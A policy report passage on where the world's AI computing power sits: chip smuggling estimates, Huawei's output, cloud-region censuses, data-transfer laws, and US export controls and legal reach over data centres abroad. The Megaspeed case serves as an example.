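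Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after 11 hours of questioning he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up there. Senators questioned him about Megaspeed again on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

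Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a total of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's count is 466,000 chips. Its figure in H100-equivalents is higher because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer than the H100.

Trade records provide another check, since a legal shipment should appear in both countries' statistics. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Such gaps can also arise innocently when a shipment passes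 through a third country, because the importing country often records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it thinks they are going.

Malaysia also shows why import figures alone can mislead. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers there in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* leaves open whether the computers were for local data centres or for smuggling to China. Malaysia is building many data centres, so both explanations are likely.

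Searches for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the mismatch in the Malaysian data. The group counts only chips that the documents name explicitly, so it presumably misses those that smugglers describe as something else, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

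### Chinese chips and the choice of unit

Customs records also miss chips that never cross a border, so any figure for China depends on an estimate of domestic production, mainly by Huawei. The published estimates use different comparisons:

- Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, falling to around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.
- CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also gives 4% for 2026, but on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips.
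- The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, as the Hudson Institute reports. That is 1 to 2%. "United States" here has to mean chips that American companies design, since Taiwan makes most of them.
- Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips at less than 1% of the output of its American competitors.

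The differences hardly affect the global distribution of computing capacity. Even if Huawei made twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, China's share of the world's new capacity would rise by less than four percentage points.

The conversion to H100-equivalents is harder to correct for, because it ignores memory, which often limits inference. Prices suggest that this omission matters. Chinese buyers paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent for H20s, compared with about $18,000 for the servers in the Supermicro case. They paid more partly because they had few legal alternatives, but the H20 also has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, which makes it a respectable chip for serving users even though it is weak for training.

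A measure that included memory would not necessarily favour China, however. On Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs AI agents, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit speed. The newest chips presumably account for much of the extra growth, and most of those chips go to the United States.

### How large the American lead is

The import data imply that the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Dan Wang gives the same ratio for current capacity in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one. Estimates of the American share of the world total are closer together. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts it at more than 70%, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) puts it at roughly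 75%. These sources may partly rely on each other or on the same Epoch AI data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Smuggling alone could explain the spread. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. If the United States had 75% of the world's 22 million, its lead would depend on the number of smuggled chips as follows:

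| Smuggled to China (H100-equivalents) | China's total | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 14 times |
| 290,000 (lower bound) | 1.5 million | 11 times |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 9 times |
| 1.6 million (upper bound) | 2.8 million | 6 times |

None of the known errors is large enough to bring the two countries close to parity, so which country leads is much more certain than the size of its lead. The evidence is not precise enough to support a claim that depends on whether the lead is sevenfold or ninefold.

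### Dependence on Taiwan

The United States has most of the world's AI chips but doesn't make most of them. Epoch AI tracks three critical components: the advanced silicon wafers that contain the processors, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC supplies the wafers and packaging for the leading American designers, and South Korean companies make most of the memory. American factories make about 10% of the world's semiconductors of all kinds, according to Marketplace's *Semiconductor imports and exports have been rising all year* (2026). Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026) reports that Taiwan has overtaken mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States because of demand for AI hardware.

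Chip buyers compete for the same production lines. IFP notes that the H200s Nvidia sells to China need the same manufacturing capacity as the newer chips that American cloud companies are waiting for. A country that wants to buy its own chips instead of renting them also has to wait for that capacity, usually behind much larger customers.

More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originates in China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

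Epoch AI nevertheless estimated in October 2026 that China is, overall, 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The study uses input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to follow chips through the economy and model a disruption in Taiwan or a break in trade. China is probably more exposed partly because it assembles so many of the world's electronics. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* explains that Taiwanese and South Korean chips often go to China first and reach the United States inside finished devices.

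For AI chips alone, the balance may be different. If Taiwan stopped exporting, existing data centres would keep running, but American companies would lose almost their entire supply of new chips. With capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the chips in use at any time are less than a year old, so growth would slow immediately. Huawei could keep making AI chips because the Chinese company SMIC manufactures its processors, though it would still need memory. At the upper estimate of its 2026 output, Huawei would need almost 40 years to bring China to the capacity that the United States had at the end of 2025. It would surely expand production in that time, but a halt in Taiwan would at first mostly freeze the existing distribution of computing power. Countries that had postponed buying chips would be limited to the computing power they could rent.

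## Which countries have training chips in their public clouds, and why

A country that relies on rented computing power may still have the machines on its own territory, where it can tax and regulate them. The big cloud companies' catalogues list the chips for rent in each region, because customers have to choose the region where a job will run. Customs records give national totals but don't show which chips are for rent.

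### The census of 2023

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) surveyed these catalogues in October 2023. It covered three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), which together had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, with Hong Kong counted separately from mainland China. Thirty of these countries had at least one region that offered GPUs. The study then sorted countries by the best Nvidia chip available, treating the A100 (2020) and the H100 as suitable for training and the V100 (2017) as suitable mainly for inference.

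| Group | Best chips for rent in October 2023 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | H100 in the United States, A100 in China | 2 |
| Compute North | A100, plus the H100 in the Netherlands | 15: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden |
| Compute South | V100 | 13: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
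| Compute Desert | None | All others |

The line between training and inference chips is practical. A V100 can train models, but it has about an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed, so a developer would need about eight times as many to match it. The country groups correspond only roughly to wealth. Switzerland was in the Compute South, and the Compute Desert included Norway, Belgium and the United Arab Emirates, which had cloud regions without any GPUs.

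China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 compared with 22. But only nine of the Chinese regions offered A100s and none offered H100s, while 18 American regions had A100s and eight had H100s.

### Later counts

The same team, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeated the exercise in 2025. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty") covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market, including three European additions, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The 2025 figures below come from ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

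| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with training chips | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with inference chips only | 13 | 9 |
| Regions with AI chips: United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips: China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips: EU | 9 | 27 |

The EU figure for 2023 is the sum of the country figures, although the census's own EU total is 11. New providers explain only a small part of the increase, since American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

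Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023, but by 2025 Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in these clouds. South Africa was the only African one. Providers may have retired the old chips, or the team may have stopped counting them. Either could also explain China's lower figure.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has adopted the method. In 2023, 13 of its members had training chips, four had only inference chips, and 21 had neither, according to OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. OECD's *AI compute* describes the current version of the method, which collects data automatically for each availability zone, one of the smaller units that make up a region. This version also adds a class between training and inference for chips, such as the V100, that can fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model a little further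 on new data.

Each zone gets the rank of its best chip, and the top class ranges from the A100 to the B300. A zone with a few six-year-old A100s therefore ranks as high as one with thousands of new B300s. A top rank is good evidence that a university could train a small model in that zone, but not that anyone could train a frontier model there.

*Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress, compares countries by income rather than by chip. High-income countries have 77% of the capacity of co-location data centres, which rent space to other companies' servers. Upper-middle-income countries have 18% and lower-middle-income countries have 5%. Low-income countries have less than 0.1%, although 9% of the world's people live in them.

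The World Bank's trade figures suggest that poor countries mostly don't make up for this by renting from abroad. The United States supplies about 87% of the world's cloud exports. In 2023, 84% of American cloud exports went to high-income countries, 2% to lower-middle-income countries and almost none to low-income ones. These figures are incomplete, since recorded American exports of $8.3 billion equalled only 4% of the revenue of the three big American providers, but they would have to be extremely wrong for the poorest countries to be heavy users.

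### What a count of regions leaves out

The biggest gap in the data is the number of chips, which providers keep confidential. None of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give a figure, but they generally agreed that an American region probably has more chips of any given type than a region elsewhere. Import data support this view. The United States had 20% of the regions with AI chips in 2025 but has received 72% of the computing power added since 2022.

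The counts also leave out machines outside the big public clouds, such as SpaceX's Colossus sites and government supercomputers. Finland was in the Compute Desert in 2023 although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The counts also omit neoclouds, which are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, has studied 19 European neoclouds. The OECD plans to add CoreWeave, the best-known American one.

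Customers can also rent chips in other countries, as ByteDance does, so for most of them the lack of a local cloud region makes access less convenient and legally more complicated but doesn't prevent it.

A count by location also leaves out who operates the machines. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share was 56% by value. The team could not identify the operator for 36% of the total value, and American companies accounted for three-quarters of the remainder. Their share of all the projects by value is probably lower than three-quarters, because a project run by Amazon or Microsoft gets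 more press coverage than one run by a local firm.

### Why the training chips are where they are

American export controls explain why Chinese clouds had no H100s, but not why Brazil or Switzerland had only V100s. The experts offered two explanations. One is that new chips reach the United States first and spread later, because Nvidia is American and has its strongest sales network there. If so, the gap should close by itself.

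The other explanation is that early demand created a lasting advantage. Few customers train large models, and most of the early ones were in the United States. Providers put their training chips there because one large cluster is more useful than several small ones, and an expensive cluster pays off only if customers keep it busy. As demand grew in other countries, developers there could send their jobs to the existing American clusters with little loss of performance, so providers had little reason to build clusters closer to them.

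Later evidence supports the first explanation for the number of countries with training chips and the second for the distribution of computing power. The number of countries with some training chips rose from 17 to 24, although the recount also covered more providers. Meanwhile, the American share of new computing capacity has kept rising. Providers seem to be placing modest numbers of good chips in more countries while building their largest clusters in the United States.

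Distance affects inference much more than training. A voice assistant has to answer within a fraction of a second, and a signal takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres and back, not counting computing time. The same delay at the start and end of a training job doesn't matter when the job lasts days. Providers therefore have a reason to spread older chips around the world for inference and keep the best ones together for training.

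The availability of electricity matters more than its price. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, a data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment would spend about $800 million a year on power, including cooling. Building it costs about $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years, so doubling the electricity price would raise the total annual cost by only about a tenth. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with its own model of where AI data centres are most profitable. In that model, doubling electricity prices would cost an American site less than a one-year delay would, and moderate tariffs on servers would cost about a third as much as the delay.

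The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead the Carnegie ranking largely because big projects move fastest there, and Germany comes last because its projects take longest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place. Such a delay could happen because the Carnegie Endowment sees grid capacity, permits and political opposition becoming tighter constraints there. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore, all in the Compute North, have each already paused new data-centre construction for a time to protect their grids.

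Unreliable power is a more basic problem in poor countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* gives an average of 87 blackouts a year in Sub-Saharan African countries, or about one every four days, compared with one a year in North America. Without backup power, each would stop a training run. Operators can install generators and batteries, but these raise the cost of projects that are already hard to finance. According to the World Bank, local investors often lack the capital, and foreign investors worry about political instability and unpredictable regulation. Demand in many of these countries is also too low to keep an expensive cluster busy.

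Six large providers opened 15 new public cloud regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024 (S&P Global, 2026). The 2025 regions, which include Amazon's in Mexico, New Zealand, Taiwan and Thailand, don't necessarily have training chips.

### Laws that keep data at home

Governments can create local demand for training chips by restricting the export of data. One expert thought European public bodies already needed to train large models on data that couldn't leave Europe. Such restrictions may be why France, Japan and Britain each had as many cloud regions with A100s as with V100s in 2023, though all three also have their own AI developers.

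Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested whether laws restricting transfers of personal data abroad attract data centres. They graded the personal-data laws of 158 countries from 0 (no rules on transfers abroad) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). By the end of 2024, 71 countries had adopted a law at least as strict as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which is graded 4. They compared data-centre openings before and after adoption.

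Across all countries, the effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In economies dominated by consumer-facing industries, which use a lot of personal data, openings rose by about a third. The effect was also larger where electricity was cheap. There was no effect on cryptocurrency mining sites, which don't handle personal data, so a general policy of attracting data centres probably doesn't explain the result.

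A strict law therefore helps only a country that already has customers and affordable power. Elsewhere, it makes foreign computing harder to use without adding any domestic computing. The study also counts data centres of every kind, so the additional centres may hold few training chips.

### Whose data centres a country hosts

The ownership of these data centres also matters to political scientists because it can give a state power over people abroad. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponised interdependence" for cases where a state can watch or cut off those who rely on network hubs it hosts. Their examples include American surveillance of undersea cables where they come ashore, and American use of SWIFT, the messaging network for bank payments, to isolate Iran. In cloud computing, the hubs are companies more than places, so much of this power lies with the companies'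 home states, to the extent that their laws reach data centres abroad.

In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) asked why some countries host mainly American data centres and others mainly Chinese ones. They counted the availability zones of the same six providers in October 2023. Of the 526 zones, 316 were in 37 countries other than the United States and China. American companies owned 219 of these and Chinese companies owned 97.

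The study considers three explanations. If trade decides the matter, countries that import more from the United States should host more American zones. If the great powers decide it, they should push their data centres into allied countries, and perhaps also into countries they have clashed with, as another means of pressure. If the host governments decide it, they should prefer an ally's data centres and avoid those of a state they have clashed with. Military conflict is thus what separates the second explanation from the third. The team tested all this with a logistic regression:

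ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × imports + β₂ × exports + β₃ × cooperation + β₄ × conflict

p is the probability that a zone in a given country is American. Imports and exports compare the country's trade with the United States to its trade with China. Cooperation is 1 for NATO members and other formal US allies, −1 for members and observers of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, and 0 for the rest. Conflict is 1 for countries that have had a military dispute with the United States since 1990, −1 for those that have had one with China, and 0 otherwise.

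In a country with average values for trade, cooperation and conflict, a zone has a 70% chance of being American. An increase of one standard deviation in relative imports from the United States raises this to 78%, and the same increase in cooperation raises it to 76%. A similar shift towards conflict with the United States lowers it to 61%. Exports make no clear difference. Security ties therefore seem to matter even after accounting for trade. Taiwan, for instance, imported much more from China than from the United States but hosted only American zones.

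Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that trade and the choices of host governments explain the pattern better than pressure from the great powers. Their evidence is fairly weak. The main model treats the zones in a country as independent, although one government's policy affects them all. When the researchers added a term for differences between countries, the model fitted better, but none of the four factors remained statistically significant. They still prefer the simpler model because the data violate an assumption of the larger one. American companies may also stay away from hostile countries, by choice or because of sanctions, which is another possible explanation for the result on conflict.

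The pattern can change quickly. Malaysia and Thailand had only Chinese zones in 2023, and Amazon opened a region in Thailand two years later. The study also takes the presence of data centres as given, so it can't explain why most countries have none.

### Training a model from a country without the chips

Suppose Nigeria's health ministry wants to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of medical text, including patient notes. None of the nine providers had AI chips in Nigeria in 2025. The job takes 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, and 64 H100s at 40% utilisation would finish it in a little over four days.

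The ministry first has to choose a region. South Africa is the only African option, but in 2023 it had only V100s. Ireland had A100s by then, so it is a more likely choice. Even there, the provider may not have enough chips free in one cluster, since the experts warned that some regions have very few. The ministry would then sign the provider's contract, directly or through a reseller, most likely under foreign law and with payment in foreign currency.

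The World Bank quotes $98 an hour for an Amazon machine with "an NVIDIA H100 chip", but the machine at that price has eight, so each costs about $12 an hour. At that rate, the whole run would cost a manageable $83,000 or so, not counting experiments and failed attempts. Buying 64 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would cost $1.9 million to $2.6 million at the World Bank's prices, before servers and networking. Finding people who can run the job may be harder than paying for it. The World Bank reports that free cloud credits often go unused in developing countries for lack of technical skills.

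Kässi and Lehdonvirta put Nigeria's data transfer law at level 3, where a public authority lists countries with adequate protection and transfers elsewhere need standard contracts, consent or similar safeguards. The ministry would need a regulator's approval in Egypt, at level 6, but could judge for itself whether the destination was safe in South Africa, at level 2. EU law would also apply to the copy in Ireland, so sending the patient notes back might require safeguards.

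Little data has to cross the border. The text is about 800 gigabytes, which takes around two hours to send at one gigabit a second. During the run, the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the data centre, and the ministry exchanges only commands and progress reports with it. The finished model is 16 gigabytes. But for those days a foreign company controls the machines in Ireland that hold the patient notes and the model, and it could stop the job.

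The ministry can avoid exporting the notes by splitting the work. It could train the model on published medical text in Ireland, then bring it home and fine-tune it on the notes. At 16 bytes per parameter, fine-tuning the whole model needs about 128 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with a few H100s would be enough. One chip could then run the finished model. The ministry would need a foreign cluster again only to train a new model from scratch.

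This approach works because the model is small. At the same hourly price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $860 million, more than the roughly $500 million cost of a data centre that could do the run in 8.6 months. Large customers negotiate lower prices, but a government that wanted to train at that scale would have good reason to consider buying its own chips.

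## The legal powers of the countries that supply the infrastructure

If Nigeria's health ministry trained a model in Ireland, American law would apply in two ways. The chips would be American-designed, so the United States could require a licence to sell them and to use them in some ways. The company renting them out would probably also be American, and American courts and agencies can give it orders wherever its machines are. China has similar authority over its own cloud companies but supplies few of the chips. Laws are better evidence of what a supplier state can do than of what it will do, since governments leave some powers unused and enforce others late.

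### How American law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the country's export controls on advanced chips. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, a chip made abroad with American software or equipment can fall under American export law even if it never passes through the United States. The rules cover practically all advanced AI chips, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

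The law also applies to a chip after its first sale. It covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, which include a change of user or purpose. A Malaysian company that sells its used Nvidia servers to a neighbour may therefore need permission from the US government.

American officials can't simply raid a warehouse in Malaysia to enforce export controls, but they can prosecute sellers and put foreign firms on the Entity List, which names companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. The threat of being listed works because world capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a data-centre company that loses access to new chips soon falls behind.

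### Controls from 2022 to early 2026

The current system dates from 7 October 2022. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture its own. At first, a chip needed a licence only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800 and its slower links. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about links and based the controls mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

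TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Since 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is lower but its performance is high for its area. Nvidia could sell the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, to China without a licence until April 2025.

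A December 2024 rule extended the bureau's controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and brought more foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Huawei depends on foreign suppliers for that memory, so the rule limits how many AI chips China can make as well as how many it can buy.

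In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend export licensing to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, covered chips and the unpublished weights of some advanced AI models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule divided countries into three tiers. Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the 22 countries in "Country Group D:5", which are under an American arms embargo and include China, Russia and Iran. All other countries, including Switzerland, Israel, India and Poland, were in Tier 2.

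Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Even with all of those chips in one cluster, a country could not have matched GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute at home in 8.6 months, which would take 105,000 H100s. Companies could apply for special authorisation to build larger data centres, but the US government would have decided whether to grant it.

The rule never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, amid protests from industry and allied governments, and repealed it in November 2026. The rule still shows that an American government was willing to ration chips to friendly countries, including members of the EU and NATO.

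The United States has since both loosened and tightened its controls on chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. On 31 May, the bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap before the confirmation, when Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed.

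### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent abroad the chips they couldn't import. The bureau had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that exception by applying the control to the hardware.

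The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere, and access through an intermediary counts. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the compute. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

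The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, according to both Wiley Rein and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 B200s, at around 36,000 TPP each. The table compares the threshold with other amounts of computing, assuming 40% utilisation for the training runs.

| Amount of computing | TPP | H100s |
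|---|---|---|
| Licence threshold of November 2026 | 12 million | 760 |
| 10^26 FLOP in 8.6 months | 170 million | 11,000 |
| Tier 2 country quota in the AI Diffusion Rule | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Astra's estimated compute in 8.6 months | 1.7 billion | 105,000 |

The threshold equals 0.75 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits. A cluster that size draws a little under a megawatt for its servers and network, and costs about $35 million based on Epoch AI's cost-per-gigawatt figure. It could train DeepSeek-V3 in about four months but would take a century to train Astra. The limit could be ten times higher if the only concern were a frontier training run at a single site. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on serving users and running experiments, and the bureau cites running advanced models as well as training them.

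The limit applies to the computing these customers receive, so a large data centre can rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. The rule adds up the computing at "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese developer might try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. Split this way, the chips would be nearly useless for ordinary pretraining, but reinforcement learning and low-communication methods such as DiLoCo could use them. Lawyers may then argue over whether the customer's software has linked the data centres.

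Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. The exemption covers a large part of ByteDance's business, but its limits are hard to enforce because chips used for recommending videos can easily be switched to training language models.

The rule also applies to data centres that already have their chips. An operator that starts giving Chinese customers significant compute needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

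A separate provision requires a licence for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption doesn't extend to the rule on Chinese customers, so Microsoft still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer in Malaysia.

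Designing chips locally does not easily free a country from American export controls. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives designers in the affected countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Malaysian start-up that wants TSMC to make its AI chip may therefore depend on a licence from the same American office as one that wants to import Nvidia's chips.

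Governments, as well as companies, face pressure. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences or downgrade its status in the export system. Officials can use all these powers quickly. The rule became public on 16 November and took effect three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual prior notice and comment. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 while the rule is in force.

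### Authority over the company that runs the machines

A state can also give orders to the company that operates a data centre. Richardson and colleagues explain the two main legal grounds. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its soil, so Ireland can rely on it for an Amazon data centre near Dublin. Under the nationality principle, a state has authority over its citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the United States can rely on it for the same data centre.

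The best-known American law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not cover them, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case. A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its possession, custody or control in response to a valid warrant or order, even if it stores the data abroad. It can ask a court to modify or cancel the order in some circumstances, chiefly when compliance would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act.

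If the Nigerian ministry rented from Amazon in Ireland, such an order could cover both its patient notes and its finished model. Encryption protects stored data if the ministry alone holds the keys, but in ordinary training the chips work on decrypted data. Amazon might also have to break either American or European law, because the EU's data protection law generally recognises a foreign court's demand for personal data only if the demand is based on an international agreement.

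Richardson and colleagues note that China can also compel its companies to provide data wherever they store it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. The CLOUD Act differs mainly in procedure, because it works through warrants and orders in individual criminal investigations. The Chinese duty is general, and a company has little chance of challenging a request in an independent court. A customer of Alibaba or Huawei therefore has less protection on paper than a customer of Amazon, though this may not reassure a government whose main worry is the United States.

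A government can use sanctions laws to stop a training run, which data-access laws alone don't allow. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, an American president who has declared a national emergency can forbid American companies from dealing with particular foreign people, companies or governments. American cloud companies then have to stop serving them. Sanctions can therefore cut off access to machines that are already running, whereas chip controls mainly block future deliveries.

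Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's computing the United States could reach through territory or nationality. They take 54% of data-centre capacity as located in the United States and add the 48% of the rest, by investment value, that American companies operate:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

For AI data centres, where American companies operate 56% of the capacity abroad by value, the same calculation gives 80%. Epoch AI's import data suggest a similar figure. If 72% of AI computing is in the United States, and American companies operate 56% of the 18% that is outside both the United States and China, the combined share would be 82%. These estimates are rough because investment value is a poor substitute for a count of chips. Chip controls reach further, since every AI project whose GPUs Richardson and colleagues could identify used American designs.

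Chinese companies operate much less computing than American companies. They were the only identified operators in eight countries, compared with 26 for American companies. Chinese operators were most common in Africa and South Asia, for example in Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. Their share of the value of AI projects was close to zero, although the data cover Chinese companies poorly.

A legal claim doesn't guarantee control. The host country can send inspectors or cut off the power, and the company may resist an order or be unable to carry it out. But an operator with most of its staff, assets and customers in the United States will usually obey American law if it conflicts with the host country's.

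### A Malaysian site, a Singaporean company and American chips

Several governments can have authority over one data centre, as the case of Megaspeed shows. The Singaporean company uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia to provide computing to Chinese customers, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). A photograph in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows a large data centre that Megaspeed is building in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia.

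| Country | Connection | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The site | Grant or refuse permits and power, tax and inspect the building, apply its own export law |
| Singapore | The company | Investigate the company and check declarations for goods that pass through the port |
| United States | The chips | Require licences, stop further deliveries, prosecute violations of its export controls |
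| China | The customers | Tell its own companies whether and where they may rent |

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents checked the company's sites with the Singaporean authorities. The agents needed this help because a chip's American origin gives them no right to enter a building abroad. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry.

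The new rule makes much of this kind of investigation unnecessary in future cases. Until November 2026, American officials had to show that chips had gone to China or that the sale had been illegal. Megaspeed now needs a licence to keep serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even if none of its chips have been moved. The equipment Nvidia found at the company's sites would be more than a hundred times the threshold if it were all H100s.

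### The security case and the objections to it

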